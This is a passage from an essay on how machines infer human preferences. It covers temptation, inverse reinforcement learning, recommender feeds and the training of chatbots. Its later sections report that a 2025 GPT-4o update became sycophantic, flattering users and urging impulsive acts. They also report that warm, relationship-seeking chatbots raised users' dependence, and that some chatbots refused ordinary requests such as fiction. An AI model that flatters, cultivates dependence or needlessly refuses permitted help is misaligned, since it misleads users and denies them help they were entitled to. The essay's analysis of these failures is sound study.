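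In the last experiment, the person on the map chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program gave a probability of 59% that she preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought she preferred the café. A learner that did not include hyperbolic discounting in its model of her inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the trip to the café as noise.

The match between 59% and 54% is limited evidence, because the first figure is one program's confidence and the second is a share of people. That share, 27 people out of 50, is also hard to tell from an even split. Still, if people had simply counted choices, most would have said doughnuts.

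A bigger weakness is that success is measured only against people's guesses. Alice is fictional, so nobody could ask her what she preferred. The people guessing may also have relied on knowing that doughnuts are tempting and that many people eat at vegetarian cafés for their health, instead of studying the route. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a better test.

They define Alice's preferences as her rewards before discounting, so the pleasure of a doughnut counts in full but its nearness does not count. Preferring something in this sense isn't the same as approving of it, since Alice could enjoy a doughnut enormously, even over the long run, and still disapprove of eating it. The definition also doesn't fit every kind of temptation. The woman who reaches for a fifth biscuit that she barely enjoys is not giving too much weight to a pleasure because it is close.

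### A gym membership that looks good only from a distance

Hyperbolic discounting also makes it unclear what a machine should help a person do. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a man who gets a reward of −1 for buying a gym membership, −16 for exercising at the next step, and 30 from the benefits at the step after that. With k equal to 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 to him at the start, so he joins. Exercising is then worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so he goes home without doing it.

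His reward function stays the same, but he has two opinions about exercise. An assistant could book him a training session or leave him in peace, and either choice would fit one of those opinions. Preferences can reverse like this under every discounting rule except the exponential one, in which each step of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion. Skalse and Abate cite this older result and prove that, for people who discount non-exponentially, inverse reinforcement learning generally can't recover enough of the reward function to identify the right course of action, even with unlimited data. A realistic model of temptation therefore improves a learner's guesses but doesn't remove the ambiguity.

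### The inversion problem

Companies that recommend posts or products mostly do not model temptation. They predict what a user will click on and hope that this is what the user wants. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) use the title phrase for any task that aims to learn a mental state from data that record only behaviour.

They imagine a smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. It reliably reorders milk. But the owner can't resist Doritos, and has settled on buying only a few small bags. The pantry learns that he finishes every bag, so it orders bigger bags, then more of them. It predicts what he will eat very well, but he now eats far more Doritos than he wants to and has mixed feelings about the pantry.

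More data would improve those predictions, and he would get even more Doritos. Kleinberg and colleagues compare behavioural data to sonar. To convert an echo's return time into a distance, a submarine commander needs physics and the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. They argue that developers similarly need psychology to infer preferences from clicks.

The comparison is a good one, but it makes the problem look easier than it is. Engineers can test sonar on a rock at a known distance, but we have no preference of known size to test a theory of clicks on. Another of the paper's examples, an algorithm that learns to read X-rays from radiologists' diagnoses, is closer to sonar. The algorithm will copy the mistakes radiologists make when they are tired, which may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift, but diagnoses can be checked against whether the patient has the disease.

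In the pantry case, somebody has to decide which mental state to look for. Kleinberg and colleagues say in a footnote to the preprint that by "preferences" they mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and add that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. This definition is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and it favours something close to approving.

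### When a longer visit is a worse one

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, three of the same researchers, had already worked out the mathematics for social media in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). They model a user with an impulsive side and a forward-looking side, who goes through a feed one item at a time. After each item, the forward-looking side still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. With probability p, an item hooks the impulsive side, and the user goes on to the next item without stopping to think. The researchers call p the "moreishness" of the content.

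The user wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and then sees another p/(1 − p) that only the impulsive side wants. If each wanted item is worth v on average, and the time it takes is worth W elsewhere, then

length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The forward-looking side also decides whether to open the app at all, and it stays away if it expects the net benefit to be negative. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, making the feed more moreish has this effect:

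| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

The company sees visits grow from 5 items to 14 while the user gets less and less out of them. Then a small further change makes the user quit, as people do when they delete an app they had been using for hours a day.

The company can't tell the net benefit from visit length alone. If it had instead made the content hold the user's real interest for longer, by raising q to about 0.89 with p at 0, visits would also last 9 items, but the net benefit would be 18 rather than 6.

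Moreishness isn't always bad either, because content that hooks people may also be better. If the value of each item rose steadily from 3 towards 4 as p rose from 0 towards 1, the net benefit would rise from 10 to a peak of about 11.5 when p was roughly 0.55, then fall. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the feed with the longest visits is not the best one for the user, it must be more moreish than the best feed, or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. The second can happen to someone with no inner conflict, for example when they watch a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done.

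Under this model, the company could also address the problem with little effort by asking some users how long they had meant to stay. If they meant to see 5 items and saw 9, the 4 extra items imply a p of 0.8, which the company could not have worked out from visit logs alone.

But Kleinberg and colleagues count only the forward-looking side's benefit as the user's welfare, although the impulsive side also has a value for each item. Even if the user loves those last 4 items, they count as a loss of 4. Anyone who thinks unendorsed pleasures matter would reject the formula for net benefit while accepting everything the model predicts about behaviour.

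### Recent results on wrong models of the chooser

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the standard models of how people choose are wrong in most applications, and that little research had examined how much this matters. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that there was still little such research. Work from 2025 and 2026 has identified several more ways a learner can go wrong.

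A learner can mistake means for ends. People choose things partly for their expected consequences, as when they order a dish for their health. According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a standard learner can infer from such choices that the dish is valuable in itself, which can lead to severe errors. For example, an assistant might keep serving a dieter salad after he has found an easier way to stay healthy.

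*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case in which the logistic rule gets the direction of a preference wrong. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains chatbots on people's judgements of their answers.) The case has four possible answers, two of one kind and two of another. People nearly always prefer answer b to d and d to c, but usually prefer c to b. No reward function can represent this circle of preferences. On the paper's measure, comparisons between the two kinds favour the first, yet the reward function that best fits all the choices gives the first kind a lower average score. The numbers are made up for a proof, so the case shows only that this can happen.

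People may also still be finding out what is good for them. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a learner that watches someone who chooses badly at first and then improves. They prove that preference learning works in some versions of this problem and can't be guaranteed to work in others.

The most relevant result for temptation is in *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026). A diner who forgets a third of his good meals would think a restaurant that is good 60% of the time is good only 40% of the time. He would choose exactly as an accurate diner would in a town where that restaurant really is good 40% of the time. The paper proves that someone who sees only the two diners' choices can't do better than guessing which is which, however long they watch.

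The observer can also interfere. Suppose a diner dismisses bad meals at restaurants he already believes in, a form of confirmation bias. If the observer arranges a run of bad meals at his favourite restaurant, he keeps going back, whereas an accurate diner would give up on it. The same test can't identify the diner who forgets good meals, because he notices bad ones as well as anybody. Nobody yet knows whether watching alone could reveal confirmation bias. The proofs also assume that diners explore by a fixed statistical rule, which real people don't do.

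A gentler version of this test might work on the dieter. An assistant could ask him to order lunch a day ahead in some weeks and let him choose at the counter in others. If he orders fruit in advance and takes cake at the counter, the nearness of the cake clearly affects him. The test wouldn't show which of the two choices was the mistake.

### Whether more kinds of data would help

A developer might hope to avoid these problems by collecting several kinds of data. If the dieter's choices show that he is drawn to cake, his ratings show that he enjoys it and his statements show that he would rather not eat it, the learner has much less to infer.

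This reduces the assumptions that a learner needs, as in the survey of social media users, but doesn't remove them. The developer still has to assume that the dieter's ratings track his enjoyment and that his statements track his approval. Reward-rational choice doesn't avoid this by treating every kind of feedback as a choice, because each kind then needs its own planner. The upside-down explanation also remains possible. The dieter could hate cake, take it by mistake, give high ratings to things he dislikes and state the opposite of what he thinks. Each new kind of data makes this explanation less plausible, but a learner can't rule it out without some prior assumption about what is plausible.

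*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a learner on tasks whose rewards the developer already knows, so that it learns how behaviour relates to reward. This is sensible for a robot that has to reach a target. To apply it to a dieter deciding whether to eat cake at lunch, someone would first have to specify the right reward, and people disagree about what that is.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest examining the person's internal reasoning. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one other hand could beat. Bob bets with great confidence, and she stays in. She may want his money and judge from the odds that she will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that he will win. These opposite aims lead to the same move. An observer who could see whether her calculation used the cards or Bob's behaviour could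 tell which aim she had, provided they knew what each part of the calculation stood for.

The dopamine experiments did something like this. Researchers separated wanting from liking by changing rats' brains and watching their faces, which they couldn't have done from records of how much the rats ate. They had to assume that licking the lips is a sign of pleasure, but that assumption is modest and well supported. It seems that researchers can tell the three components apart well enough for most everyday purposes with separate measurements and a few assumptions of this quality, though these can't establish which component a machine should serve when the three conflict.

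### How people want to be modelled

Charlie Steiner, who proposed the measure of competent preferences, goes further and denies that there is one true set of values for a learner to find. On his view, a person is a physical system that observers can describe in many ways, and each description comes with its own preferences. When he says he likes dancing, he is thinking of his day in terms of activities such as dancing or taking the bus, but when he says he likes the taste of sugar, he is thinking of sensations that last a few seconds. Neither description is wrong, but a machine that used only the description in terms of sensations might keep him at home eating sugar instead of letting him go dancing.

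Choosing the most detailed description would not help, because a model that explained every movement a person made would imply that he wanted whatever he did. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same uninformative answer among the simplest explanations. This is why Steiner wants a learner to model people the way they want to be modelled.

This changes how a machine should handle doubt. Suppose it has ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine rate a strange new meal at 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it at 1,000. If one of the models were true and the machine didn't know which, it would make sense to average the ratings, which gives about 102, and serve the meal. Steiner thinks most people would instead want the machine to give more weight to the pessimistic models and to stay with situations in which the models roughly agree. This seems wise even for someone who believes that true values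 exist, since a lone rating of 1,000 is more likely to be wrong than right.

Steiner's proposal is circular, because a machine needs some model of a person before it can work out how that person wants to be modelled. He accepts this, saying that the process has to start somewhere and that its starting point affects the result. A milder view is that people do have preferences, but inconsistent ones, and that a learner should look for an approximation that covers the contradictions.

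Letting people decide how a machine models them also puts approving above the other components again. The man who is ashamed of dancing might well ask for a model that treats his love of dancing as a weakness. His request may be the best guide available to how much weight each component should have, but it is a less convincing guide to what he liked. If he loved every minute of an evening's dancing, a model without that fact is incomplete, even if he would prefer to leave it out.

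## What language models trained on written examples and ratings have learned

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the value learners that most people now encounter. Their training data come from several sources, and none of these is labelled as evidence of wanting, liking or approving.

Suppose the man who is ashamed of dancing asks a chatbot to plan his Saturday, and the plan leaves out the dance hall. The model may not have learned that people can love something they disapprove of. It may have learned this but still favour plans that fit his principles, because its training rewarded them. Or the company may have a rule against recommending nightlife to anyone. Evidence about what information a model has is poor evidence of which plans it favours, and a company's policy may not reflect either.

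### Ordinary text and written answers

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) divides training into two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. It can then continue a document but works poorly as an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant, mostly using human feedback.

Ordinary text contains all three components. People write restaurant reviews, diaries about relapses, and novels about characters who break their vows. To predict such text well, a model has to learn that a gambler may long for the casino, get little pleasure from it and be ashamed of going. Large models therefore probably have information about unendorsed pleasures, although people probably write more about dramatic lapses than minor ones. Pre-training doesn't make a model give priority to any of the components, since a pre-trained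 model would continue a pamphlet against drinking as readily as a wine list.

Post-training usually begins with written answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training on "ideal responses written by humans or existing models", followed by reinforcement learning. OpenAI presented an early example, InstructGPT, in 2022, before ChatGPT. The company told its human annotators to consider whether a response was helpful, honest and harmless. The training then merged these judgments into a single reward, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out.

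Someone who writes an ideal response for a model to learn from approves of the answer, but not necessarily of everything it helps people do. For example, a contractor who never eats sugar can write an excellent recipe for chocolate cake. Written answers may therefore often help with pleasures that the writer, or even the user, does not endorse.

But when the user mentions a conflict, such as craving cake while on a diet, the contractor has to decide how much the craving and the pleasure should count. The model then learns the contractor's judgment rather than the user's.

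### What people reward when they rate an answer

Ratings are harder to interpret than written answers. A rater could give a response a high score because they enjoyed reading it, wanted to keep talking, or judged it to be good.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares what people say matters to them in AI responses with what they rate highly. The data come from PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first rated how important seven qualities of AI responses were to them, including factuality and safety. They then held several conversations in which up to four models answered the same opening message, and scored each answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 responses.

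Length had the strongest link with the scores, although the survey had not asked about it. Other things being equal, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. Lists and headings were associated with scores 1.9 points higher, and refusals or disclaimers about being an AI with scores 2.1 points lower. Cautious phrases made almost no difference, even though participants had rated the importance of safety at about 80 out of 100 on average.

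Ratings seem to reflect some of what people approve of, not just momentary liking. Chen and colleagues also measured how strong each model was on each quality by asking how other participants had perceived its answers. People who said that a quality mattered to them gave somewhat higher scores to models that others found strong on it. The effect was about 0.9 points, which is small next to the 52 points between the best and worst answers in a typical conversation. Ratings also seem to reflect reactions to features that people never mentioned as priorities.

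Longer answers may also be better, and readers found them more factual and informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations favored longer ones less, so even the preference for longer answers partly followed what people said they wanted.

The study's results are less encouraging for learning how a particular user weighs things. People differed consistently in how much they rewarded length, but with a median of six conversations per person, the researchers could estimate those differences only poorly. Information about the person improved predictions of which answer they would prefer by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general improved them by 1.11 points. It would presumably be at least as hard to learn how much a user's own pleasure counts toward their approval. With so little data, a chatbot would mostly have to rely on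 the average across users.

### Principles written by the developer

Some developers also use written principles, which a model applies when it judges answers during training. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale quote an instruction from an early version of this method to choose the response "least likely to be viewed as harmful or offensive to a non-western audience". A rule of this form can only count against an answer. If one answer suggests a dull evening and another suggests going dancing, the model chooses the dull one unless another principle rewards enjoyment.

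More recent principles try to balance caution with other aims. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. Claude is meant to consider the user's immediate wants, final goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing. For wellbeing, it should give weight to the "long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests", without being paternalistic. Anthropic also considers excessive caution a real downside and does not regard an unhelpful answer as automatically safe.

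OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* is about the company's statement of how its models should behave. OpenAI says it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

Both companies contrast a user's longer-term good with what the user wants at the moment, and so rank wanting below something close to approving. They are less clear about liking. Flourishing might include the taste of a biscuit, and an hour on a website might be beneficial because the user enjoyed it, but the companies' wording doesn't settle either point. If the woman who is cutting down on sugar asks Claude for a biscuit recipe, respect for her autonomy favours giving it to her, while concern for her wellbeing might favour mentioning her diet. Anthropic mostly leaves such balancing to the model's judgment.

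Askell and colleagues also worry that Claude could generalise badly from a narrow rule. If Anthropic taught Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this did the person no good, Claude might come to care more about protecting itself than about helping. If they are right, a company policy on one subject could change what a model favours on many others. They present this as their current understanding and accept that Claude's behaviour may not always match their intentions.

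### The flattering update of April 2025

The best-known case of a model moving towards what pleases people in the moment is an update to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

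OpenAI says its reinforcement learning combines many reward signals, based on whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

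The weights given to these signals determine how they are combined, much like the rules for combining liking, wanting and approving, and a small change in the weights can change which answer scores higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user says he is about to resign in a rage. A flattering answer scores 4 on the main signal and 9 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a frank answer scores 7 and 5. If the users' ratings count for 40% of the total, the frank answer wins by 6.2 to 6.0. At 45%, the flattering answer wins by 6.25 to 6.1, and training starts to encourage flattery.

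Before the release, a small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' response and released the update, and later called this the wrong decision. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

A thumbs-up can measure whether someone liked an answer rather than whether they endorse it. People can press the button seconds after reading, while they are still enjoying being told that they are right, and they may not endorse the same answer a week later. A developer might reasonably treat answers that receive a thumbs-up as approved examples, but some of them may be answers that people only liked.

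The evidence for this explanation is limited. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of users, and published no figures on how much each change contributed. It called its explanation an early assessment.

### People who liked a chatbot less and wanted it more

A larger experiment measured liking and wanting separately. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbot behaviour meant to build a relationship with the user, such as joking, claiming to have feelings or sharing supposed secrets. The researchers used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. They added different amounts of it to Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very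 warm.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After each conversation, they rated how engaging and likeable it was from 0 to 100, and these ratings were the measure of liking. The main measure of wanting was how sad people felt each week when the conversations ended.

At first, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth conversation the difference was 4 points, because people had tired of the warmer versions and grown fonder of the colder ones. The sadness rose over the month in every group, and somewhat faster with the warmer versions. People who had used the warmer versions were about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future, but their emotional and social health was no better.

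Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by how their own liking and wanting had changed:

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanting did not rise | 13.8% | 18.1% |

Liking and wanting moved in the same direction for nearly two thirds of participants. The worrying group is the 23% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. However, wanting rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%, so about 28% would have been in that group if the two changes were unrelated. The table is therefore better evidence that liking and wanting tend to move together than that warm chatbots often make them diverge.

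The comparison between versions is stronger evidence that warmth matters, because the researchers assigned the versions at random. For every 23 people who used a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more ended up in the worrying group. When the people using the warmer version also talked about emotions instead of politics, there was about one more for every 11.

Sadness at the end of a conversation is an imperfect measure of wanting, because it is distress at losing something. The rise in sadness also came mainly in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose access. Participants could also spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end, which gave a behavioural measure. Of those who had talked to it for a month, 44% did so, but on average people said goodbye to the warmer versions about as often as to the colder ones.

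A developer who collected ratings only after first conversations would correctly conclude that people find warmer versions more engaging, which was still true after a month, but would overestimate the benefit almost threefold. Kirk and colleagues suspect that such short-term ratings partly explain why models have become warmer. In their tests of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, relationship-seeking behaviour rose by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. The results do not show how much of this wanting the participants approved of. Someone who is sad to lose a chatbot might be glad to have had its company, or might wish she had called a friend instead.

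### How models rank pleasure

Errors in the opposite direction, towards what people approve of, are harder to document. Researchers often describe the values in a model's answers using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten values, which includes tradition, security, benevolence and hedonism. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) defines hedonism in this scheme as valuing "pleasure or sensuous gratification for oneself".

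*Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compared the morals that people and language models drew from the same stories. Language models labelled 588 of the human morals and 392 of the models' morals with Schwartz's ten values. The models' morals expressed values more often than the human ones did, whichever model did the labelling. Models may lean towards what sounds worthy, although anybody stating a moral tends to mention things that people approve of. The finding covers the ten values in general, so it does not show that models neglect pleasure in particular.

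*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models and found that those scoring higher on hedonism tended to score lower on following rules (a correlation of −0.32) and on social responsibility (−0.30). These correlations are weak, each accounting for only about a tenth of the variation between models, and they don't show what caused the pattern. One possibility is that training a model to follow rules reduces the value it gives to pleasure.

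*The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) ranks all ten values in several models by testing them on moral dilemmas that become harder step by step. One dilemma about hedonism begins with a walk down a busy street, past a tired person with a sign saying they are hungry and need help. Putting one's own pleasure last here is decent, but it doesn't show that someone would object to a friend enjoying a slice of cake.

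Hedonism in Schwartz's sense is a poor match for the question because it means pleasure for oneself. A chatbot does not eat or drink, and its hedonism score may reflect how it talks about self-indulgence. A value learner needs to weigh a particular user's enjoyment against that user's disapproval of it.

Nobody seems to have measured directly whether language models give too little weight to pleasures that people don't endorse, though a fairly simple experiment could do it. Researchers would write pairs of messages asking for help planning an evening. Both people in each pair would rate their enjoyment of dancing 9 out of 10, but one would approve of dancing and the other would be ashamed of it. If a model suggested dancing to 80% of those who approved and 20% of those who were ashamed, the difference would measure how much the disapproval affected its suggestions.

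The researchers could also ask the model to predict how much each person would enjoy the dance. A model that predicted 9 and still recommended staying at home would have the information but give it little weight. Repeating the test after each stage of training would show when the gap appeared. The test could not settle the moral question of whether a gap of 60 points was too large.

### What people want by default and on request

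Developers could ask users directly how a model should treat their pleasures. The PRISM survey came close to doing so. It asked 1,500 people in 75 countries to describe, in two to five sentences, how an AI should always behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted the answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness came first, with 49% of people requesting it. Some of the other counts were:

| What people mentioned | Wanted it | Mixed or unclear | Did not want it |
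|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure, enjoyment or humour | 75 | 2 | 2 |
| Human-like behaviour | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Safety guardrails | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Influencing users, or bias | 12 | 5 | 265 |

Only 5% of people asked for pleasure, even counting humour, but the other 95% may still think it important. No one asked for meaning in life or self-respect, and people plainly care about both. The survey took a median of 13 minutes, and people answered with what first came to mind about a machine that many people think of as a tool.

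Still, a model trained on these statements as approved examples would have very little to learn from about enjoyment. Only two people opposed enjoyment, so the statements would leave a gap, as the lunches without desserts did, rather than teach the model that people dislike pleasure. The exact counts are uncertain because sorting the answers took a lot of judgment. When a second person independently sorted a tenth of them, the two sorters agreed only moderately.

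People also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request. One wrote that it should never sound human "unless otherwise asked", and another ruled out abusive language unless a user expressly requested it. The question had invited people to describe how behaviour should vary by context, so they might not all have thought of this unprompted. But the distinction is useful, and people can't express it when they can only pick one of two answers.

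It allows for unendorsed pleasures, which a simple list of approved behaviour does not. Someone may not want a chatbot to bring up gossip or erotica but may still want to be able to ask for it. The woman with the biscuits could tell an assistant to leave them off the shopping list unless she adds them herself. But a request may come from the craving that a person disowns, as with the takeaway ordered at midnight. An alcoholic might want to set a stricter rule in advance, under which the assistant waits an hour before telling him where to find an open bar.

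### Refusals and the adult mode that OpenAI put on hold

Some refusals may deny people pleasures or help for no good reason. In the PRISM survey, a few people complained that AI systems had flagged fiction they had written, and one described a chatbot that wouldn't help them rehearse coming out to a hostile parent. These complaints don't show how common needless refusals are. Chen and colleagues found complaints about refusals or evasions from only 3% of participants, though their automatic search probably missed some.

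In the same data, people gave lower scores to answers with refusal language, so users' ratings are unlikely to be the main cause of refusals. Needless refusals more likely come from safety training or company rules. However, the PRISM conversations date from late 2023, and current models may refuse different things.

Whether a language model writes sexual content depends heavily on company policy. OpenAI's rules of February 2025 permitted erotica only in specific circumstances, according to the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" that would let verified adults create erotica with ChatGPT. The company planned to launch it in early 2026.

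OpenAI's wellbeing advisers objected, warning in January that users could become emotionally dependent and that children could get access, according to *OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. OpenAI's staff listed compulsive use and the crowding out of real relationships among the risks. At one point, the system for estimating users' ages classed about 12% of minors as adults. Altman argued that the company should "treat adult users like adults".

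OpenAI later put the plan on hold indefinitely. The company said it wanted to focus on other products, Thubron reports in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*. In September 2026, the mode still had no launch date and the restrictions remained, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

The advisers worry about dependence, in which people's wanting outgrows the benefit they get. The experiment with warm chatbots gives this worry some support, although it did not involve erotica. Under Altman's argument, adults would decide for themselves, whether or not they later approved of their choice. But the company's decision to hold erotica back is weak evidence about what ChatGPT has learned. A model may have learned from ordinary text that many people enjoy erotica, and may be able to write it well, even if the company forbids it because the company can't reliably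 tell a fifteen-year-old from an adult.
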